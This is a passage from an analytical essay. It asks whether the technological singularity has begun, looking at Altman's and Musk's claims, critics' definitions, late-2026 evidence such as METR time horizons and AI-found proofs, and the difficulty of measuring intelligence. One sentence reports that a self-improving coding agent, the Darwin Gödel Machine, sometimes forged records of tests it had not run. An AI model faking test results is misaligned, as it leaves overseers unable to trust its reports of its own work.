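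The cost of electricity limits the third loop. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards that level once machines build the data centres. He gives 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, so a dollar's worth of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would pay for about 20,000 queries. Engineers would need cheaper power or more efficient machines to lower the cost further.

Loops like these don't have to make the growth rate rise. Suppose AI capability, x, improves at a rate proportional to the stock of chips, y, and the stock of chips grows at a rate proportional to capability:

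dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx.

Both then settle into exponential growth at a rate of √(ab), which is 10 per cent a year if a and b are both 0.1. Altman writes of "exponential technological progress". But as with Kurzweil's exponential, the shape of the curve can't show that anything began recently.

The loops are also older than modern AI. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and in Kremer's model of population growth, people and ideas multiplied one another for most of history. Altman has made a similar claim before. In *The Merge*, a 2017 post quoted by McGill (2025), he wrote that the merger of people and machines "has already started" and was a few years in, citing phones, social media feeds and search engines. AI does much more of the work in the 2020s, so the definition needs to specify how much it must do for the singularity to have begun.

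The essay *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* argues that Altman had something specific in mind, namely Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. That would give the event horizon a date, but Altman's essay doesn't mention Codex and refers to coding agents only in passing.

### Past it, in it, or on the eve of it

In July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A single moment is hard to reconcile with a singularity that happens bit by bit. On 6 December, in a conversation released by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Over eighteen months he had said that people were past the event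 horizon, then in the singularity, then just before it.

The statements are compatible if he means that the loops have started but the most dramatic discoveries are still to come. In December he said the next models would be able to invent things that were previously impossible to invent, such as new chips and perhaps space elevators. According to *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a translated account of the conversation on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that history is no longer a reliable guide.

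Altman also called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself and on how intelligent it may become relative to people. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes his reason: "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". The limits are meant to keep people from crossing Vinge's prediction horizon. Altman doesn't think they have to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter, which would move the horizon. But if such limits can work, people have not passed a point of no return, so "event horizon" was the wrong image in 2025.

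Musk uses the image of an event horizon to mean a point of no return. LaPresse (2026) reported that in January 2026 he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon. At the end of that month he described a social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity". According to Fortune (2026), he added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which is a measure of energy rather than intelligence. In July he wrote that AI was already superhuman at many things and that "we are in the Singularity".

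On 22 November Musk posted that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mark 2026, *Elon Musk*). *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post by srmanuel (2026), reports that Musk also welcomed readers to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of self-driving software. A system could make cars safer without having superhuman intelligence, and vice versa.

### The definitions behind the replies

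In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, nobody making these claims had defined the term and nobody but him had asked them to. Reporters supplied their own definitions. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. Stanciuc describes the singularity as the point where change driven by AI outruns people's ability to follow it, which could happen without AI improving itself, and vice versa.

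Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who wrote the University of Sydney reply, rely on Vinge and name two conditions for the singularity: a system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They argue that today's models fail the first because their weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use them. Making a model smarter takes another training run, which people start. This is true of most current systems, but Good's argument never required a machine to alter itself. His machine designs a successor, which a model with fixed weights could do. The stronger part of their objection is that people still run the process of improving models.

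Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If they are right, nothing could meet or fail their second condition, and the singularity as they define it would be an ill-formed idea rather than an event that has yet to happen.

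Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed after a security incident at OpenAI, assumes that a singularity would involve people losing control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Good did not require such independence, since even a docile machine could start an intelligence explosion.

Quiroz-Gutierrez says that Kurzweil's singularity involves an unmistakable break, whereas Altman's is a gradual change. But Kurzweil's curve has no break either, and the contrast fits Vinge's version better.

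Marcus tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. People can still switch the systems off, have not merged with machines, and can still see some way into the future. To test AI against Good's definition, he lists ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, and counts at most two that AI can do. He wrote this in the summer, before the mathematical results of October and November, so the count may be out of date. But Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so Marcus's conclusion would hold if there were even one that AI still couldn't do as well as the best humans.

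Two other leaders of AI companies have used more cautious language. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential". Marcus considers "foothills" safer than what Altman and Musk said.

### The evidence in late 2026

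AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. According to Axios, Anthropic says its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Axios noted in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. AI's share of the code overstates its contribution to progress. If coding took a third of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, research would go only one and a half times as fast.

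Cunningham and colleagues found that AI can't yet keep progress accelerating on its own. This counts against an explosion driven by machines alone, but not against Altman's loops, which include the extra people and the money for more chips.

*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an early experiment with less human involvement, the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Japanese company Sakana AI. A coding agent reads the records of its own test, proposes one change to its code, makes the change and takes the test again. An archive keeps every working version, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, so that the agent can return to an earlier one and avoid dead ends. After 80 generations, its score on a standard coding test had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On another test, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, compared with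 16 per cent for the best human-designed agent.

Kahn concludes that Altman may be right. The agent's changes still helped when the researchers replaced the underlying model, so the agent had not merely adapted to one system. But it rewrote only the software around a model, where Ord expects gains to run out soon, and people chose the tests. The agent also sometimes forged records of tests it had not run, so a loop without people can also improve the wrong thing.

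The mathematical evidence is stronger. Altman predicted in his essay that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights, and it did. By August, OpenAI had reported that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems. In October, the company released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The result limits how closely any efficient method can approximate the best answer to many problems, under the standard assumption that the hardest of them have no fast exact solution.

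A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November, as did OpenAI's proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

These results show that AI can now do what the best mathematicians could not, which is part of Good's definition, but not that AI is getting faster at improving AI. The matrix result also sets a limit that no machine can beat, however intelligent.

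AI has upset human plans in cryptography. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. 凤凰网 reports that cryptographers were used to safety margins of decades, and that eight technology companies have now brought forward their switch to newer methods to the first half of 2027. The prediction horizon has moved closer here, but only in one field and for one kind of forecast.

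The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by the evaluators at METR, calculates from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power and data would suggest a slowdown.

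That figure supports the claim that something changed in 2026 better than it supports Altman's smooth curve. An exponential gives a sevenfold difference between those periods only if the pace was already rising about 2.7-fold every year. If the pace instead jumped in early 2026, the trend broke, which is closer to the broad mathematical sense of "singularity" that Vinge used in 2005.

The cause of a fall in loss also matters, because more chips, better human ideas and research by AI would all reduce loss, but only the last is self-improvement. OpenAI's post suggests that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which implies that the largest effect has yet to come.

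### Whether anything could refute it

Some of Altman's predictions can be tested. He wrote that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world, and that technological progress would keep accelerating. Several years of slower progress would prove him wrong about the acceleration. But someone who thinks the singularity is still ten years away could make the same predictions, so even if they came true, they wouldn't show that it has begun.

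Altman's own account rules out other possible tests. How life feels can't be one, because on his account the singularity has arrived if life feels strange, and people have simply got used to it if life feels normal. He also told his December interviewers that GDP might fall while people's quality of life rose a great deal, because AI makes things cheaper. That is possible, as falling prices can hide real gains, but then growth might never reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent even if the change had happened. The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", which is a good reason to want a test that doesn't depend on his judgement.

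The best case for the gradual reading is that many real changes have no exact start date. Historians can't name the year when the Industrial Revolution began, yet Britain clearly became an industrial country between 1700 and 1900. The critics' own arguments support this reading. Marcus thinks intelligence has many dimensions and doubts that there will be "a single magic moment", and Riemer and Peter reject the idea that intelligence is a single ladder. If machines overtake people at chess in one decade, at mathematics in another and at housework in a third, there may be no date that qualifies as the singularity.

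A gradual change can still have a threshold. Suppose people's research improves AI by 10 per cent a year, and AI's own research adds an amount proportional to its capability, starting at 0.1 per cent a year.

| Year | Improvement due to people | Improvement due to AI | Total growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 39 | 10% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
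| 45 | 10% | 82% | 92% |

The curve is smooth and reaches infinity early in year 47, but AI's contribution overtakes people's on a definite date, soon after year 39. An author could choose that crossing as the threshold, and laboratories could try to measure it by comparing the speed of research with and without AI. The evidence from late 2026 shows that AI's contribution is no longer negligible, but not that it has overtaken people's.

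The table also shows what it could mean to say that a singularity has begun before any threshold is reached. In year 30, AI's contribution is already rising, and the same equation produces everything that follows. But Ord's argument about measurements implies that nobody in year 30 could know whether AI's contribution would keep rising, so anyone who said then that the singularity had begun would be making a forecast.

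## The problem of measuring intelligence

A growth rate of 10 per cent a year has a definite meaning for population or computer speed, but it means little for intelligence without a scale. People can often agree on which of two AI systems is better without agreeing on how much better it is, and most definitions of the singularity depend on the size of that difference.

### What a ranking leaves out

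An ordinal scale ranks things, like the finishing order of a race. A cardinal scale also shows how far apart they are, like the runners' times. A ranking is enough for Chalmers's AI+, which only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but his AI++ requires a scale that measures the size of differences. His proportionality thesis relies on percentage gains, which also need a meaningful zero. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

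Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability is even as good as Celsius is for temperature. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, and report the share a system gets right. A higher score is some evidence that a system is better, but equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability. If the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to one in a hundred attempts would transform the world, while going from 60 to 61 would matter far less. Lewis points out that nobody can tell from a ranking alone whether progress is accelerating or has stalled.

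### One chess record, three growth curves

Chess has an unusually good record of progress, because programs play one another and the results are clear. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating that chess players use is a logarithm of this strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant.

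Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year and regularly plays a copy of its original self. The table ignores draws.

| Year | Gain in rating | Odds of beating the original | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially at 33 per cent a year, and the share of games won levels off. All three columns describe the same games, and nothing in the games makes any one column the true measure of skill.

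In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) defines the singularity as the point where a machine that can redesign itself starts to grow exponentially in intelligence. He observes that exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Whether a singularity occurs by his definition can therefore depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### What survives a change of scale

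Ord shows that taking logarithms can remove super-exponential growth but not a finite-time singularity. If capability follows the super-exponential curve e^(t²), its logarithm is t², which grows more slowly than any exponential. But if capability follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 10, its logarithm also goes to infinity at t = 10.

| Year | Capability | Natural logarithm of capability |
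|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10 | no value | no value |

The logarithm climbs much more slowly, but it still passes every finite level before year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either one grows without limit, so does the other. Chess ratings and odds are similar, as are capability and its square. The share of games won is not similar to either chess measure, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Two researchers with similar measures will agree on whether there is a finite-time singularity and on its date, but they may disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential and about r, the exponent in the growth equation. For the hyperbola in the table, r is 2 if they measure capability and 1.5 if they measure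 its square.

If capability suddenly starts rising twice as fast, the curve has a corner at that point, and its slope doubles there on any smooth scale. Gradual acceleration may not appear on every scale, since a curve that bends upward on one can be a straight line on another that is equally reasonable. This is a problem for definitions of the singularity. Growth to infinity in finite time depends little on the scale, but hardly anyone expects it, while gradual acceleration is much more plausible but depends heavily on the scale.

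### Infinities that come from the scale

Measures that aren't similar can disagree about whether anything became infinite. A system that completes 90 per cent of its tasks fails once in every 10 tasks on average. At 99 per cent it fails once in 100, and at 99.9 per cent once in 1,000. The number of tasks per failure is

1/(1 − reliability),

which goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100 per cent. If reliability starts at 90 per cent and rises by one percentage point a year, the number of tasks per failure is 100/(10 − t). This is the same hyperbola as before, multiplied by ten, and it has a singularity in year 10.

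In year 10, the system stops making mistakes at one kind of task, which is no more extraordinary than when pocket calculators did so long ago at adding small numbers. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, after the infinity that physicists removed from the edge of a black hole by changing coordinates.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter gives a similar example. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If someone measures intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program's intelligence goes to infinity as it approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5, and a perfect program doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than one at 0.001.

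The last fraction of a per cent of reliability can still matter a great deal. If a job has 1,000 steps and every step must succeed, a system that is 99 per cent reliable at each step almost never finishes it. A system that is 99.9 per cent reliable finishes 37 per cent of the time, and one that is 99.99 per cent reliable finishes 90 per cent of the time. For someone who wants to delegate long jobs, tasks per failure is therefore the more useful measure, even though it becomes infinite if the system never fails.

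Physicists can tell a coordinate singularity from a real one because certain measures of curvature have the same value in every coordinate system. If one of these measures becomes infinite, changing coordinates cannot make it finite. Nobody has found an equivalent measure of intelligence. Any score A that goes to infinity can be rescaled to A/(1 + A), which stays finite, so anyone who predicts infinite intelligence has to explain why the unlimited score is the right one.

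### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, could become infinite in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the measure, and Tadepalli later used it to estimate how fast capability grows. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and records whether an AI agent completes it. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

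The evaluators can also use an 80 per cent success rate, which gives a much shorter horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 1.5 hours at 80 per cent. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, an 80 per cent horizon of 1.5 hours would imply a 50 per cent horizon of 4.7 hours. The reported 12 hours is longer, so success falls more slowly with task length than a constant chance of failure would imply. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them changes the level about eightfold but hardly affects the trend.

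A system with an infinite time horizon would complete tasks of this kind with perfect reliability, however long they were. Ord points out that it might still lack creativity or be unable to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. He also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself make generation times shrink quickly, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks AI systems can manage rather than how fast they work.

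The estimates also depend on the tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical method that lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

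By then the best models could do most of the tasks, which made it hard to tell them apart. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR published an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. But models do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically.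 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside companies are lower too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's trend. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two highest on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

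The time horizon is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at work with checkable results, but weaker evidence about how the pace of improvement is changing. Hours are a cardinal scale for time, but nothing shows that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is as large a step in ability as going from one-week to two-week tasks.

### Learning efficiency and universal intelligence

According to Ord's summary, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On this view, the thing to measure is capability per unit of input, rather than capability alone. The inputs include training data, computing power and any knowledge the designers built in.

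Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand practice games and the other after a billion. They are equally capable, but the first learns a million times more efficiently. If intelligence is measured by this efficiency, a company that doubled a model's capability by using four times as much data and computing power would have made it more capable but less intelligent. Choosing between capability and efficiency can therefore reverse a ranking, unlike choosing between ratings and odds.

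Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent, π, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. If there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits, their weights would be ½, ¼ and ⅛. An agent that scored 1, 0.8 and 0 in them would have an intelligence of 0.7, out of a possible 0.875.

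The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It would need unlimited computation, so real machines can only get closer to it. Hutter writes that, at face value, such an upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. In noughts and crosses, a program that never makes a mistake can't improve, however fast its computer becomes. But people may be so far below AIXI that a rapid climb towards it would look like an explosion to them. Hutter can't rule out that people are already near the limit, but he thinks this is less likely.

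The limit is 1 because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards and made the weights add up to no more than 1. A different scale could put AIXI at infinity and still rank it first, but neither scale would show how large the gap is between people and AIXI. The definition is also impossible to apply exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights and can change the ranking.

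### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Chalmers and Vinge distinguish a faster mind from a more intelligent one. Hutter examines the distinction by imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds notice no difference unless they can see the outside world, which then appears to slow down.

Suppose the speed of some minds relative to ours follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), where t is the time in our years. By our year 5 they have lived through about 7 years, by year 9 about 23, and by year 9.99 about 69. They live through infinitely many years before our year 10, but that future could be ordinary from their point of view.

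Outsiders would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them slowly, but eventually their equipment would be too slow. Hutter adds that an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Neither insiders nor outsiders would observe an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks whether one would have happened at all.

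Whether growth reaches infinity can depend on the choice of clock as well as the choice of scale. In Solomonoff's example of shrinking doubling times, the research programs always need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. Measured in that time, computer speed grows exponentially without end, but in calendar time it reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at a finite date.

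If the extra computing power goes into adding more minds, no individual mind becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but Hutter sees no clear rule that larger groups make better decisions.

Speed matters most when a mind gets faster and its surroundings don't. The mind then has more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve, at least until it runs out of useful information. A chess program that examines more positions before its clock runs out plays better moves. By Legg and Hutter's definition, it has become better at achieving its goal, even though its programming is the same. This makes it hard to exclude speed from intelligence altogether.

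### Which humans, which tasks, how often

"Human level" can be defined in several ways, even though comparing machines with people seems to require no scale, only a judgment of which is ahead. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg distinguishes minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence), which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI.

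*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the definitions of AGI that forecasters use. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median forecast of 2050 using a demanding definition that includes a limit on cost. Part of the 23-year difference may therefore come from different meanings of "AGI".

| Threshold | Whom the machine must match or beat | Tasks |
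|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's AI | An average human | Intelligent behaviour in general |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | Cognitive tasks that people typically do |
| LEAP's AGI | The top 10 per cent of experts | 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost |
| Legg's full AGI | The most exceptional people | The whole range of human cognition |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest person, by a wide margin | All intellectual activities |

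As worded here, all five leave open how often the machine may fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models scored 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough, and 96 to 98 per cent on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The same models could therefore count as perfect or unreliable, depending on whether a test measures their best, average or worst performance.

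Small error rates add up quickly when a test requires every answer to be right. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would require giving them the same repeated test.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the exam is not a random sample of easy tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, argues instead that a test of human-level vision should establish what people can do independently of how well the models perform. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 per cent of the wrong answers in their exam to visual perception, so a definition restricted to text would put current models much closer to the human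 level.

### Measuring AI research instead

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that they don't need a measure of intelligence, because ability at AI research is enough to drive the feedback loop. This is Chalmers's strategy of replacing intelligence with a capacity that amplifies itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index leads to more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the score further.

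The index is only an intermediate step in Davidson's loop, so its scale doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. If Epoch stretched the scale, the same research effort would appear to produce more points, but each point would add proportionately less labour. Labour has a natural unit, the human researcher, but that unit becomes less useful if an AI has ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have had.

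Evaluators can also measure a model's research ability by how much time it saves people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

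This method compares the times that two groups take to reach the same result, so it requires only ranking results and measuring time, not measuring how much better one result is than another. For example, a chess program that gains 400 rating points in four years instead of eight has improved twice as fast, whether people measure the gain in points, odds or games won. Ord's example of a decade of progress in one year is a speed-up of this kind, which makes it a better basis for a threshold than a percentage gain in intelligence.

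The pilot covered one task whose result a computer can check, and people took part in every run. Research also includes deciding which questions are worth asking, and METR's staff found the AI-designed tests useless. A measure of "ability at AI research" therefore again depends on the choice of tasks.

Estimates for a whole laboratory are less certain. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson takes the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power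 for experiments could slow it.

Measuring a speed-up also requires a baseline. In the pilot, the baseline was the group with the older model. For a whole laboratory, it is how fast people would have progressed without AI, which becomes harder to estimate as fewer researchers work without it.

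## The definitions tested on the same imagined futures

Authors define the singularity by different conditions, so better measurements alone would not settle whether it has happened. Sanders noted in December 2026 that the word still had no agreed measurable threshold. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) collects many of the competing definitions, and other writers have tried to sort them.

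### Three ways of sorting the definitions

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the debate into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
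| Event horizon | Vinge | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | This feedback rapidly produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

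Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computing to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what happens after such minds exist. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim because it assumes that progress keeps its old pace. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. If nobody can predict anything about superhuman minds, nobody can predict that they will quickly build better ones. Vinge's milder position of 1998, that their progress would be less understandable than ours, avoids this problem.

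Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If this average, k, is below 1, a single improvement leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting itself, which is ten at k = 0.9 and a hundred at k = 0.99. Above 1, the expected total has no limit unless something slows the chain. The threshold is exact, but using it requires a way to tell whether two improvements are of similar size.

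Yudkowsky also expects a singularity thesis to include premises and consequences as well as a definition. An old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity as the "inflection point", when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He objects that this definition doesn't explain why that moment would matter.

Sandberg includes the inflection point in a longer list of nine meanings, sorted by what changes: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to a new form of organisation, a complexity disaster, an inflection point and infinite progress. Any of these might be local or global, and fast or slow. The inflection point is where growth on an S-curve is fastest, halfway to the ceiling. Sandberg cites an estimate by D. J. LePoire that physics reached its halfway point around 1925, so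 by this definition the singularity in physics would already have happened.

A complexity disaster is a crisis caused by growth itself. In one model of cities, larger cities produce more per person, so they grow ever faster until they run short of resources. Each time this happens, they need a major innovation to avoid collapse. The time between these innovations is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size and β measures how steeply output rises with size, so it shrinks as the city grows. If β is 1.2, a city a thousand times as large has a quarter as long between innovations.

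Amnon Eden looks for features that all serious accounts share. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, named two: acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. In 2016 Eden added superintelligence, which he said the earlier definition had left implicit. He also noted that some authors expect superintelligent machines and others superintelligent people, so "singularity" can mean either a grave threat to humanity or its greatest triumph.

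Eden overstates his case when he claims that his three features fit every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century. Nordhaus's test for an economic singularity doesn't require superintelligence, and Kurzweil concedes that his curve has no discontinuity. Eden could answer that Kurzweil still describes a turning point in history, but whether something is a turning point depends partly on the observer's perspective. Eden himself gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that this step would matter more than earlier ones in cosmic evolution.

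### Four futures

Applying all the definitions to the same events shows when they disagree in practice, which sorting them doesn't. Four imagined futures are enough to distinguish most of them.

**Overtaking.** AI improves by 20 per cent a year, on a scale where such percentages make sense, until machines surpass the best people at every intellectual task. Machines then design their own successors, but each improvement is harder than the last, so the rate stays at 20 per cent. World output keeps growing by 3 per cent a year. Sandberg calls a similar case a "linear takeover", because a rising line can cross a flat one without accelerating. Steady progress may still look like a sudden leap as machines pass through the narrow human range, because differences between machines far below that range look small to us. The steady economy is the least likely part of this future. In a model by Robin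 Hanson, output doubles in months once machines can replace workers instead of assisting them.

In the **stall** scenario, AI's efficiency at research follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) from 1 to 1,000 and then stops rising. AI excels at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but people are still better at judging work that has no clear right answer and at learning from a few examples. People also do a tenth of the tasks in the economy, and nothing can replace those tasks, so AI can raise output at most tenfold. Ord takes a gap between checkable and uncheckable work seriously, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with verifiable answers. Even unlimited computing power might not help current systems with other problems.

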